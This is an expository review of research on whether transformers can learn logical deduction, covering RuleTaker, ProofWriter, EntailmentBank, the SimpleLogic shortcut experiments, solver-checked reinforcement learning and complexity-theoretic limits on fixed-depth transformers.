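This rule comes from the paper's opening example, where Bob is big and round, Alan is blue, rough and young, Charlie is big, blue and green, and Dave is green and rough. Under the other three rules, big people are rough, people who are both round and big are blue, and rough people are green. No sentence states that Bob is green, but he is big and therefore rough, and because he is rough he is green. This proof applies two rules in a row, so the question "Is Bob green?" has depth 2. Forward chaining also yields that Bob is blue, Charlie is rough and Alan is green. Under the closed-world assumption, "Bob is kind" is false, because only someone young and round is kind and nothing makes Bob young.

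Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Half the theories describe the properties of people such as Bob, and half describe animals that chase, eat or like one another. True and false answers are equally common in each dataset, so guessing is right 50% of the time. No theory appears in both the training and the test questions.

The network was RoBERTa-large, a transformer that its developers had trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. Clark and colleagues then trained it to take a theory and a statement and produce the same answer as the formal reasoner. The training examples labelled each statement only "true" or "false" and included no proofs.

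### Results at familiar and unfamiliar depths

Each model scored over 99% on new questions of the kind it had trained on. The table shows the accuracy of all five models on the same test questions, grouped by depth.

| Deepest training questions | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
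| 2 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The model trained to depth 3 did almost as well at depth 5, which is the best evidence in the paper that RuleTaker had learned something more general than the chains in its training data. The model trained to depth 2 got only 71.1% at depth 3 and 37.2% at depth 5, and Clark and colleagues do not explain why one extra level of training made such a difference. Depth 5 is also only two levels beyond depth 3, and the same generator produced the training and test theories.

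Some of these scores are much worse than guessing. The model trained on lookup questions had learned to label anything the text does not state as false. Most of the deep test questions are about statements that can be proved, so the model systematically got them wrong. The same tendency probably explains the 37.2%.

Depth is still a problem for some current models, but the results depend on the test. According to *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), the accuracy of eight recent models falls toward chance beyond depth 10, largely because they increasingly call provable statements unprovable. The four best models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), however, lose very little accuracy on a proof-completion task as the proofs get longer.

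### Checks on what the network had learned

If RuleTaker answers "true" because it has followed the rules, deleting a sentence that the proof needs should change its answer. Clark and colleagues tested this on 5,904 provable statements by deleting one sentence of the theory at a time. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the answer stayed the same over 99% of the time. When every proof needed the sentence, the answer changed only 81% of the time, whereas a theorem prover's answer would always have changed. In the other 19% of cases, RuleTaker still answered "true" although the conclusion no longer followed, so something other than the proof must have been enough to produce that answer.

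The models had mixed results on theories written by people. One was a well-known puzzle about exceptions, in which birds can fly unless they are abnormal, and ostriches and wounded birds are abnormal. Every model except the lookup model solved it almost perfectly, but the puzzle has only 40 questions. Clark and colleagues also wrote four sets of rules about electrical circuits. On the largest, with 12 rules, the model trained to depth 5 scored 76.7%, while the model trained to depth 1 scored 97.5% and even the lookup model scored 91.9%. Evidently a system can do well on these questions by answering "false" whenever the text does not state something.

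The more deeply trained models failed almost entirely on conclusions whose conditions the circuit did not meet. Many of these failures involved rules whose condition and conclusion have different subjects, such as the rule that a bell is ringing if a current runs through it. The generator rarely produced such questions, so the models had little training on them. Clark and colleagues call this a "blind spot" and point out that other gaps in the generator could have similar effects.

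The ParaRules dataset tests whether models can handle varied wording. It contains 40,000 questions for which crowdworkers freely rewrote the facts and rules. For example, "Bob is cold" became a sentence about Bob sitting in the snow and crying. Without training on such language, the best model scored 66.6%, ranging from 85.8% on lookup questions to 25.4% at depth 4. After training on other paraphrases, it scored 98.8%. Training could therefore overcome the difficulty with wording, at least for this kind of rewording. The underlying facts and rules were still simple ones about people and their properties.

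A theorem prover would give the same answers if someone replaced "big" with "zig" throughout, but RuleTaker was more sensitive to words. When Clark and colleagues systematically replaced every word in the depth-3 data with a random one and trained a network on the result, it scored 83.3% instead of 99.3%. RoBERTa's prior knowledge of English therefore made the task easier to learn. The network still scored far above chance, but it could have done so by applying rules or by picking up regularities in the data.

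RuleTaker could at least reason from premises that contradicted what it had learned about the world. It was given the premises that metals conduct electricity, that plastic is a metal and that nails are plastic, and it answered that a nail conducts electricity. This is only one example, but a model relying on what it had learned about plastic would presumably have answered that the nail does not.

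#### Random theories are mostly easy

Richardson, who helped design RuleTaker, and Sabharwal raised a more serious doubt in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021). They pointed out that randomly generated theories are seldom hard. When they ran the RuleTaker problems through Z3, a standard solver, they found that for the median problem it never had to try out a value for a statement or backtrack.

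Richardson and Sabharwal built harder problems from satisfiability, the question of whether a set of sentences can all be true together. Satisfiability is closely related to entailment, since a conclusion follows if the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. A set of sentences with few constraints is nearly always satisfiable, and one with very many nearly never is. The hard cases are in between, where a set is about as likely to be satisfiable as not, and superficial features are little help in predicting the answer. They wrote problems of this kind in RuleTaker's style, with only five to seven basic statements each. Two models that had scored 97.5% and 98.7% on the ordinary test scored 57.7% and 59.6% on these problems, where guessing would score 50%.

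This shows that a score of 99% covered a much smaller part of deduction than one might have thought. It does not prove that RuleTaker was bad at chaining, because many of the new problems need reasoning by cases, which the original data hardly required. When Richardson and Sabharwal trained a transformer on large numbers of hard problems instead, it averaged 93.4% on problems with 5 to 12 basic statements, but its accuracy was close to chance on hard problems with 50 statements.

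### What was claimed, and where logic remained

Clark and colleagues claimed that, within a limited language, a transformer could emulate how a formal reasoner maps inputs to outputs. They did not claim that it followed the same steps, and the deletion test suggests that it often didn't. Zhang and colleagues later argued that networks trained this way learn statistical shortcuts instead of inference.

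RuleTaker's rule language was limited. A rule could have only one variable, so it could not express "anyone married to a member is a member", which involves two people. Rules also could not have "Smith or Jones is at work" as a conclusion, or state that a country has exactly one capital. Theories had to be short because the network could read only 512 tokens. The treatment of negation could also produce odd results. Given only the rule that a car without gas is not working, RuleTaker concludes that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that there is gas in the tank.

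People could use RuleTaker without writing any logic, but training it this way required logic. Even in ParaRules, where crowdworkers wrote the sentences, the answers came from the underlying formulas. For example, one paraphrase says that Charlie has green teeth, which the dataset counts as Charlie being green, although that does not strictly follow.

Mistakes in the logic therefore became mistakes in the training data. ProofWriter, which introduced the next system, reported that some RuleTaker theories broke the rules of the formal language, and that a bug had let through a few theories with more than one defensible set of answers. It regenerated the data and added a version with the open-world assumption. Richardson and Sabharwal compared that version with their own solver-based implementation and found that about 1% of the labels did not match.

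### Writing out the proof

The system in *PRover* (2020) produced a proof along with its answer by predicting which facts and rules belonged in the proof and how to connect them. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) used T5, a transformer that takes in text and produces text, to write the proof as text. They compared two ways of generating it.

The all-at-once version takes the theory and the question and generates the answer and the entire proof. The iterative version does forward chaining, with a network in place of the procedure that applies the rules. The network learns only to generate one new conclusion that follows from a single rule. With the theory about Bob, it might first generate "Bob is rough", along with the fact and the rule it used. An ordinary program adds this sentence to the theory, which puts "Bob is green" one step away, and runs the network again.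 The program repeats this until the network outputs "None", then looks for the question among the conclusions and assembles the proof from the recorded steps.

Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on theories with questions up to depth 3 and tested them up to depth 5. They gave credit for a proof only if it exactly matched a correct one.

| Depth | Correct answers, all at once | Correct answers, iterative | Correct proofs, all at once | Correct proofs, iterative |
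|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 95.4 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The all-at-once version was slightly better at writing proofs of familiar depth, but at depth 5 it got 27.4% right, against 87.8% for the iterative version. Iteration also helped with the rules about circuits. On the largest set, the iterative version answered 97.1% of the questions correctly and the all-at-once version 83.3%.

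#### Why single steps carried over to longer proofs

The main reason is that the iterative version splits a question of depth 5 into a series of questions of depth 1, and the network was trained on thousands of these. The program around the network handles the repetition, so the network doesn't have to learn the number of steps. Errors could still add up. If every step failed as often as the one-step proofs in the table, and a single failure ruined the proof, about 79% of five-step proofs would be correct, but the actual figure was higher.

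The all-at-once version has to generate a proof longer than any it saw in training. Its output format may have made this harder, because the proof string begins with the last rule applied and works back to the facts, and the intermediate conclusions come only at the end. The network therefore has to write the final step before any of the steps that lead to it.

Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* that writing steps is not enough to get this benefit. They trained small transformers on stories from CLUTRR, the dataset of family relationships, with two, four or six stated relationships. The networks wrote a whole proof in one go and then the answer. They had trouble writing valid proofs of lengths missing from their training, even lengths between those included. When the stories used simple template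 sentences, networks that answered directly tended to do better than those that wrote a proof first. But when Gontier and colleagues supplied the correct proof, networks trained to use proofs beat the direct ones on stories of up to six relationships. A written step apparently helps only if it is right, and a wrong one may do harm. These networks had only a few million parameters and had to learn the family rules from examples, so the comparison with ProofWriter is not exact, but ProofWriter's all-at-once results are consistent with these findings.

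*Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) describes a network that repeats computation without writing out sentences, by passing its internal vectors through the same block several times before answering. It scored 97.6% on RuleTaker problems after training on only 5,000 of them, although that score does not measure how well it would do at reasoning depths absent from its training data.

ProofWriter's iterative proofs record the steps the system took to reach its answer, whereas an all-at-once proof may be an explanation the network generates for an answer it reached some other way. But the iterative method uses forward chaining, which wastes work deriving conclusions the answer doesn't need. These conclusions also lengthen the input, and the network can process only a limited amount of text.

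Tafjord and colleagues trained another model to identify the missing facts that would make an unprovable statement provable. In the library example, the correct output for Tom would list two facts, that he teaches at the school and that he is a member, either of which would let him borrow maps. On test theories like those in training, the model listed exactly the right set of facts 94.5% of the time. The task allowed only one added fact at a time.

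### Proofs that people wrote

Clark and colleagues had suggested that training data for sentences without a clear formal meaning might have to come from people. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of this kind, EntailmentBank. For each of 1,840 grade-school science questions, trained annotators wrote out a tree of steps showing how the answer follows from simple statements. For example, one step concludes that a mirror reflects light because a mirror is a reflective object and reflective objects reflect light. The trees average 3.2 steps. The work took about 600 paid hours, whereas RuleTaker's generator could produce 100,000 questions without annotators.

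No formal reasoner checked these trees. The annotators used the looser notion of entailment from natural language inference, so the conclusion of a correct tree can be false even when all its premises are true.

Dalvi and colleagues trained an all-at-once model like ProofWriter's on the trees. It produced a perfect tree for 35.3% of the questions when given exactly the statements it needed, 25.6% when irrelevant statements were mixed in, and 2.9% when the statements had to be found in a large collection. The last figure is low partly because a separate search component found only 66.1% of the necessary statements on average.

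The scores are also too low because the automatic scoring counts a tree as wrong if it groups the same statements differently, even if it is just as good. When people judged 50 trees from the easiest task, they accepted 58%. That is still far below what ProofWriter achieved on template English, and real reasoning errors were common. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees and judged only 30 to be correct. Most of the others either repeated one of their premises or drew a conclusion that did not follow. One tree was supposed to explain why someone looking into a dark room couldn't see the person inside, but the model concluded that they could.

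Generating one step at a time helped here too, but much less. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) compared the two methods with the same model and code on the version with irrelevant statements. Writing the whole tree at once gave 27.1% perfect trees, and writing it step by step gave 31.8%. The test trees came from the same collection as the training trees, so the model was not tested on unfamiliar lengths, where ProofWriter's iterative version had gained most.

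Ordinary language also makes it harder to choose the next step in a proof. In a small RuleTaker theory, a program can derive everything and look for the answer afterward. Science facts allow too many conclusions for that, so the model has to be given the statement it is trying to prove. But a model given the goal tends to generate steps that lead to it but don't follow from the premises. In one example, the statement to prove was that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The only premises were that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. Dalvi and colleagues' model concluded that the next new moon would occur 28 days after June 2. That gives June 30, but neither premise mentions June 2.

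Yang and colleagues gave the model the goal and trained a second network to check whether each proposed step was valid. Their system searches among possible proofs and rates each one by its weakest step. This raised the share of perfect trees from 31.8% to 33.3%, a gain about as large as the usual variation between training runs. To find the bottleneck, they added the correct steps to the model's proposals, which raised the score on their validation questions by 29.2 points. Making the second network recognize every correct step added only 0.8 points, because it could not accept a step the model had never proposed.

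## Whether trained models learned to infer or learned statistical shortcuts

The deletion test by Clark and colleagues suggested that RuleTaker could answer problems about facts and rules without relying on a proof. Helwe, Clavel and Suchanek (2021), in *Reasoning with Transformer-based Models*, attributed the near-perfect scores on such problems to patterns in the training data. Transformers trained to judge whether one sentence entails another had already learned a similar shortcut, predicting entailment whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. For example, such a model would predict that "The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists" entails "The presidents advised the tourists."

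Word overlap of this kind is a statistical shortcut, a feature that lets a model predict the answer without making the inference. It comes from the way people wrote a particular dataset, and adding counterexamples to the training data largely fixes it. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argued that logic problems contain shortcuts that are much harder to remove, because they come from logic itself. Their experiments used BERT, a 2018 model far smaller than today's, so the scores are out of date. But their argument is about training data, and researchers still generate logic problems in much the same way.

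### Problems that BERT could solve in principle

Zhang and colleagues wanted the problems in SimpleLogic to be so simple that only the reasoning could go wrong. Every problem is about one person, Alice. In one example, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. Three rules settle it: shiny people are tame, tame people are friendly, and friendly people are dull. The problem also contains dozens of irrelevant rules. Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and each rule has one to three conditions. The reasoning depth is at most 6. The wording never varies, and no problem uses the word "not".

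The researchers proved that, with the right parameters, a BERT with *n* layers can solve every such problem that needs at most *n* − 2 steps. They worked out those parameters by hand. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot contains a code for an adjective and a truth value, which is 1 if the network has proved that Alice fits the adjective and 0 if it hasn't. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that are always true fill the empty slots. A fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all dummies.

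Each of the following layers does one round of forward chaining. Through attention, every condition finds the places where its adjective is a conclusion and copies the truth value from there. Attention mixes information from many places, so the copy is inexact, but it is at least 0.8 for a proved adjective and at most 0.2 for an unproved one. The layer then adds up the three values for each rule. If all three conditions are proved, the sum *s* is at least 2.4, and otherwise it is at most 2.2. The new truth value of the conclusion is

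10 × [max(0, *s* − 2.3) − max(0, *s* − 2.4)]

which is 1 when *s* is 2.4 or more and 0 when *s* is 2.3 or less. The last layer reads off the answer to the question. The standard BERT has 12 layers, and Zhang and colleagues programmed one with these parameters that solved every problem up to depth 10. If a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, then, it is not because the network is too small. But the proof doesn't show that training will find these parameters.

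### Two ways to sample the same problems

The researchers generated training problems in two ways. Rule-priority sampling draws facts and rules at random, then computes the answer by forward chaining. Label-priority sampling first sets which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but the two differ in how often they produce each one. The correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on how it was sampled, so a model that had learned it should do well on both kinds.

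Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method and trained BERT on each set separately and on a mixture of the two. They also made a third test set by slightly changing label-priority sampling so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs. The table shows accuracy by reasoning depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
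| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
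| Both | Changed label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Each model did very well on the kind of problem it was trained on and much worse on another kind. Training on both kinds did not help with a third kind, where accuracy at depth 6 was 55.2%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The label-priority model's scores on rule-priority problems fall to 53.0% at depth 2 and then rise to 69.2% at depth 6. A model that followed chains of rules and sometimes made mistakes should do worse as the chains get longer, so this one was probably relying on something else. The rule-priority model scores over 99% on label-priority problems up to depth 2. It may have learned to chain a few rules and used shortcuts for longer chains.

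### Why counting the rules works

SimpleLogic has no "not", so adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but can never cancel old ones. Problems with more rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true".

A tiny example makes this clear. Suppose the only adjectives are kind, calm and tired, and each rule has one condition. There are then six possible rules, such as "If kind, then calm". Alice is kind, and the question is whether she is tired. The rule "If kind, then tired" is enough to prove it, and so are "If kind, then calm" and "If calm, then tired" together. We can go through every possible set of rules and count how often the answer is "true":

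| Number of rules | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is "true" | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, someone who answers "true" whenever there are three or more rules will be right 85% of the time without reading any of them.

The same thing happens in the real data. The answer is "true" for 49.9% of the rule-priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. More facts also make "true" more likely, while more conditions per rule make it less likely. The exact relationship depends on the sampling method, so a shortcut learned from one set can fail on the other.

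To test whether BERT was using the number of rules to predict the answer, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced training set, in which "true" and "false" were about equally common for any number of rules up to 80. The original rule-priority model scored 88.3% on balanced problems at depth 6, down from 95.5%. A model trained on balanced problems scored 94.4%, so BERT could learn to solve them, and their difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the drop. It also scored higher than the original model on label-priority problems at depth 6, with 68.1% compared to 57.3%.

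Balancing, though, required discarding most of the generated problems. If a small share *p* of problems have the rarer answer, one has to generate about 0.5/*p* times as many problems as one wants to keep. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so the factor is about 5.5. Among those that also have a certain average number of conditions, 97.5% are true and the factor is 20. Among those that also have 58 rules, the factor is 55.6. Any number of other features, including some that nobody has thought of, could also predict the answer, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing them all is infeasible.

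### How far the argument reaches

The experiments show convincingly that BERT scored well on familiar problems without having learned to apply rules in general. They are less conclusive about what it had learned instead. Balancing the number of rules recovered about 11 of the 38 points lost at depth 6. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the rest to other shortcuts, but they did not demonstrate this.

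*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that reasoning is a special case because the rules of logic define the right answer for every well-formed problem, while in speech recognition only examples can define it. This is a reply to the possible objection that no statistical model does well on data unlike its training data. The argument seems right for SimpleLogic, since the test problems contained nothing new.

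The claim that adding rules never makes a provable statement unprovable also assumes that the rules don't contain "not". RuleTaker's rules could contain it, and under the closed-world assumption a new fact can then invalidate an earlier conclusion. The number of rules may still help predict the answer in RuleTaker, but logic no longer guarantees that it will.

It is less clear whether the argument applies to models that write out their steps. BERT had to give a single label for the whole problem. The number of rules is a good clue to that label, but it is almost no help in choosing the next step, such as "Alice is tame". For this reason, *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) adds proof steps to the SimpleLogic data so that a network can learn to choose the next inference. A model that writes steps can still guess the answer and write a poor justification for it, especially if training rewards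 only the answer.

Even that kind of training can work on a simple enough task. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer learned to follow chains of links by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training reinforces what earns a reward. The reward depended only on the final answer. Trained on chains of at most 4 steps, the transformer solved every test chain of up to 11 steps. The theory behind this result requires some simple examples in the training data, and following links is much easier than choosing among rules with several conditions.

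Shortcuts also remain a problem in newer tests. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning, reports that a crude procedure scores 71.8% on its questions, where guessing among the three answers (true, false and uncertain) would score 33.3%. The procedure answers "uncertain" if the statement in question does not occur in the paragraph, and otherwise looks for negative wording.

### Choosing hard problems on purpose

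One can also generate problems for which counting is little use from the start, rather than balancing easy problems afterward. Richardson and Sabharwal did this by sampling satisfiability problems near the balance point, where about half are satisfiable. Among transformers trained on problems with ten basic statements, the one trained near this point scored 86.4% on hard test problems, against 78.7% for one trained on the whole range and 77.1% for one trained only on the easy extremes. It also did best on easy problems. Larger problems remained difficult, however. Their best model, trained on problems with 5 to 12 statements, scored 80.7% on hard problems with 20 statements and 72.7% on those with 30.

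Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, used more natural sentences. They defined five fragments of English, each with a few sentence patterns, and asked three transformers whether sets of 15 to 30 sentences were consistent. A theorem prover supplied the correct answers. Average accuracy ranged from 74% to 94% across fragments.

Most random contradictions have short proofs, so the researchers also trained models on contradictions with long ones. The table shows how many contradictory sets the models recognized. A short proof has at most 12 lines and a long one at least 42.

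| Example from the fragment | Ordinary training, short proofs | Ordinary training, long proofs | Hard training, short proofs | Hard training, long proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some non-artist is a beekeeper | 98 | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Every artist chases some beekeeper | 99 | 74 | 61 | 94 |
| Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter | 99 | 70 | 33 | 99 |
| Every artist who is not a dentist is a carpenter | 70 | 42 | 61 | 96 |
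| Every non-artist chases some beekeeper | 98 | 70 | 72 | 73 |

As expected, models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. But models trained on hard problems also struggled with easy ones, and limited computing power can't explain why a model recognizes 99% of the difficult contradictions in a fragment and only 33% of the easy ones. Some of the high scores overstate the models' ability, because in three of the fragments the models often called consistent sets contradictory, classifying only 50% to 61% of them correctly. In the second and third rows, however, they classified 86% to 90% of the consistent sets correctly, and the pattern is just as strong.

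Richardson and Sabharwal had found that training on hard problems also helped with easy ones. Their result probably differs from that of Schlegel and colleagues because their hard set still included some short proofs, which Schlegel and colleagues had filtered out of theirs.

Schlegel and colleagues also used a program to construct contradictions of a chosen length. One example is the set "every artist is a beekeeper", "every beekeeper is a carpenter" and "some artist is not a carpenter". Reversing one link, so that every carpenter is a beekeeper, makes the set consistent without changing the number of sentences or the words in them. Of the three transformers, only RoBERTa learned to tell contradictory sets from consistent ones in the simplest fragment. After training on chains of 2 to 6 links, it scored 96% on chains of up to 10, but only 54% on random problems from the same fragment, although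 the chains covered every type of contradiction possible in that fragment. But RoBERTa trained on constructed problems from two fragments together scored 88% on random problems from one of them, while models trained on that fragment's constructed problems alone averaged 48%.

A successor study, *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025), combined the two approaches by sampling problems from five fragments near their balance points. Accuracy now fell steadily as the fragments became more complex. The transformer T5 scored 88.3% on the simplest and 70.1% on the hardest, which includes sentences such as "Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him". Training on all five fragments together raised the score on the hardest to 82.2% when the training set grew from 120,000 to 600,000 problems, but lowered accuracy on every fragment when the total stayed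 at 120,000. The models also did worse on problems with larger vocabularies than those they were trained on. These experiments date from around 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### Training on more varied logic problems

If narrow training data encourages shortcuts, more varied data might prevent them. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, generated 100,000 problems with a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, about 50 rules of inference and proofs of up to eight steps. They also added misleading premises, such as a statement that supplies only one of the two conditions a conclusion requires. The models learned to write out the steps as well as the answer.

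After this training, the average score of LLaMA-3.1-70B on existing logic benchmarks rose from 57.4% to 66.1%, compared with 61.4% after training on RuleTaker's problems. This training also raised scores in mathematics by 3.3 points and in programming by 6.2. Morishita and colleagues left synthetic logic sets out of the evaluation because models tend to overfit to superficial cues in them, so these gains carried over to differently written problems.

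They also trained a smaller model on versions of the data that each lacked one ingredient. The variety of the logic apparently mattered more than the variety of the language. Removing the misleading premises lowered the model's logic score from 52.2% to 49.9%, and cutting the rules of inference to two lowered it to 50.4%. Using only 100 words, or one wording per formula, didn't change the logic score but slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks.

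This is good evidence that synthetic training can be useful outside its own data, but weaker evidence that it removes shortcuts, because some of the benchmarks, including ReClor and LogiQA, contain shortcuts themselves. The study also did not repeat SimpleLogic's most informative test, which uses the same kind of problems sampled in a different way.

### Rewarding steps that a solver has checked

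Reinforcement learning can reward the reasoning as well as the answer. Logic-RL (2025) rewarded only correct answers and the right format. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes Proof-R1, which also has a solver check each step. The model lists each step's premises, conclusion and rule of inference, and the solver tests whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they don't, the step fails, and later steps that cite it fail too. Credit for a correct answer goes only to steps that the answer depends on, so true but irrelevant statements get none of it.

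Step checks during training improved the model's reasoning steps much more than its answers. On the hard part of the ProverQA benchmark, Qwen3-8B answered 90.3% of the questions correctly after training without step checks and 92.6% after the full training. The share of steps that passed the strictest check rose from 57.7% to 90.2%. Rewarding only answers had evidently left many faulty steps in the model's reasoning.

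Zhang, Mao and colleagues then took a model trained on ProverQA and tested it on two other datasets. The table compares it with the original model and with one that learned by imitating example proofs.

| Test set | Measure | Original model | Imitation | Proof-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Correct answers | 80.9 | 82.2 | 94.9 |
| ProofWriter | Steps that follow from their premises | 77.1 | 64.7 | 97.6 |
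| FOLIO | Correct answers | 88.9 | 85.6 | 90.9 |
| FOLIO | Steps that follow from their premises | 64.5 | 63.2 | 82.6 |

On ProofWriter, imitation made the answers slightly better and the steps much worse, while Proof-R1 improved both. FOLIO is a harder test of transfer, because people wrote its problems and some need rules for "every" and "some" that the training did not include. There the answers improved by only two points, but the steps by 18. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) found a similar advantage for formal proofs, where rewarding individual steps beat rewarding only the finished proof in most settings.

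These results are the best answer so far to the concern about shortcuts, since a model can't get an invalid step past the solver by counting rules. They do not show that formal encodings are unnecessary, because Proof-R1 receives every premise in both English and logic, and the solver uses only the logical version.

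## What complexity theory says transformers can deduce

BERT learned shortcuts on SimpleLogic even though, as Zhang and colleagues proved, some weights would have let it apply the rules correctly. Those weights use about one layer for each step of a proof, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and proofs can be any length. Researchers have used computational complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, to ask whether other weights could handle proofs of any length with the same layers. For rules with several conditions, such weights almost certainly don't exist if the transformer has to answer immediately, but they do exist if it can write out its steps first.

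### Conclusions that have to wait for others

Forty librarians can check forty teachers' applications for library cards at the same time. But no matter how many librarians are working, none can conclude that Rosa may borrow maps until someone has concluded that she is a member. The only way to avoid this wait is to combine the two rules into one beforehand, which soon becomes impractical as the rules get more complicated.

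Computer scientists describe this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute "and", "or" and "not". The number of gates measures the total work. The circuit's depth, the longest path from an input to the output, measures how many steps have to happen one after another. The table shows four classes of problems, where *n* is the length of the input and "polynomial" means no more than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.

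| Class | What it takes to solve the problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | A circuit of polynomial size with the same depth for every *n*, which may also use gates that detect a majority | Multiplying two numbers |
| NC | A circuit of polynomial size whose depth grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n* | Finding out whether a chain of links connects two points |
| P | A polynomial number of steps, one after another | Finding out whether facts and Horn rules entail a conclusion |
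| NP | A polynomial number of steps to check a proposed solution, though finding one may take longer | Finding out whether a set of sentences can all be true |

Each class contains the ones above it. Most researchers think all four are different, but nobody has proved it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question.

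### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A transformer that answers in one pass works much like a shallow circuit, because each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of digits it calculates with grows no faster than log *n*. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and connects these circuits. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. It needs majority gates because attention averages over as many as *n* tokens. If the number of digits is also fixed, the transformer can't solve every problem in TC⁰.

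Making the network wider doesn't help much. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its vectors get longer or it receives extra blank tokens, as long as this growth is polynomial in the input length.

Applying Horn rules is probably beyond TC⁰. For these rules satisfiability, and with it entailment, is P-complete, which means that the problem is in P and that a very simple translation turns every other problem in P into it. The translation works because rules can describe any circuit. For every wire, we need one statement that it is on and another that it is off. An "and" gate with wires 1 and 2 as inputs and wire 3 as output then becomes three rules:

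on(1) ∧ on(2) → on(3)
off(1) → off(3)
off(2) → off(3)

Other gates work similarly, and the circuit's inputs become facts. Forward chaining then computes the circuit's output. If a transformer of fixed depth could answer all questions about Horn rules in one pass, it could therefore evaluate any circuit of polynomial size, and TC⁰ would equal P. These rules have at most two conditions each, so the format of RuleTaker or SimpleLogic can already express them, given enough adjectives.

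So unless TC⁰ equals P, every fixed-depth transformer that answers in one pass must get some of these questions wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal add that, unless NC equals P, this remains true even if the number of layers grows with log *n* or any fixed power of log *n*.

The result guarantees only that a given network will fail on theories of some size, which could be far larger than anyone needs. It does not explain RuleTaker's errors, because RuleTaker's theories were small, and a large enough network could handle all theories of that size.

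### A chain of *n* statements

Rules with one condition each are easier. Suppose the library has grades of membership, and Rosa has grade 1. One rule gives anyone with grade 1 the rights of grade 2, another gives anyone with the rights of grade 2 those of grade 3, and so on up to grade *n*. These rules are in random order, mixed with others that don't help to reach grade *n*, and the task is to decide whether Rosa has the rights of grade *n*.

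On paper, this takes *n* − 1 lines, one for each rule. A transformer that applies one rule per layer needs about as many layers. But Merrill and Sabharwal found a way to do it with far fewer, by combining rules before knowing whether they apply to anyone. The network first records which grades a single rule connects. It then joins these links in pairs, so that "1 leads to 2" and "2 leads to 3" give "1 leads to 3". Joining the results in pairs gives links that span up to four rules, then eight, and so on. Each doubling takes two layers. One tries every possible midpoint between every two grades, and the next checks whether any midpoint worked. With 18 other layers to set up the calculation and read off the answer, the total is

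18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉

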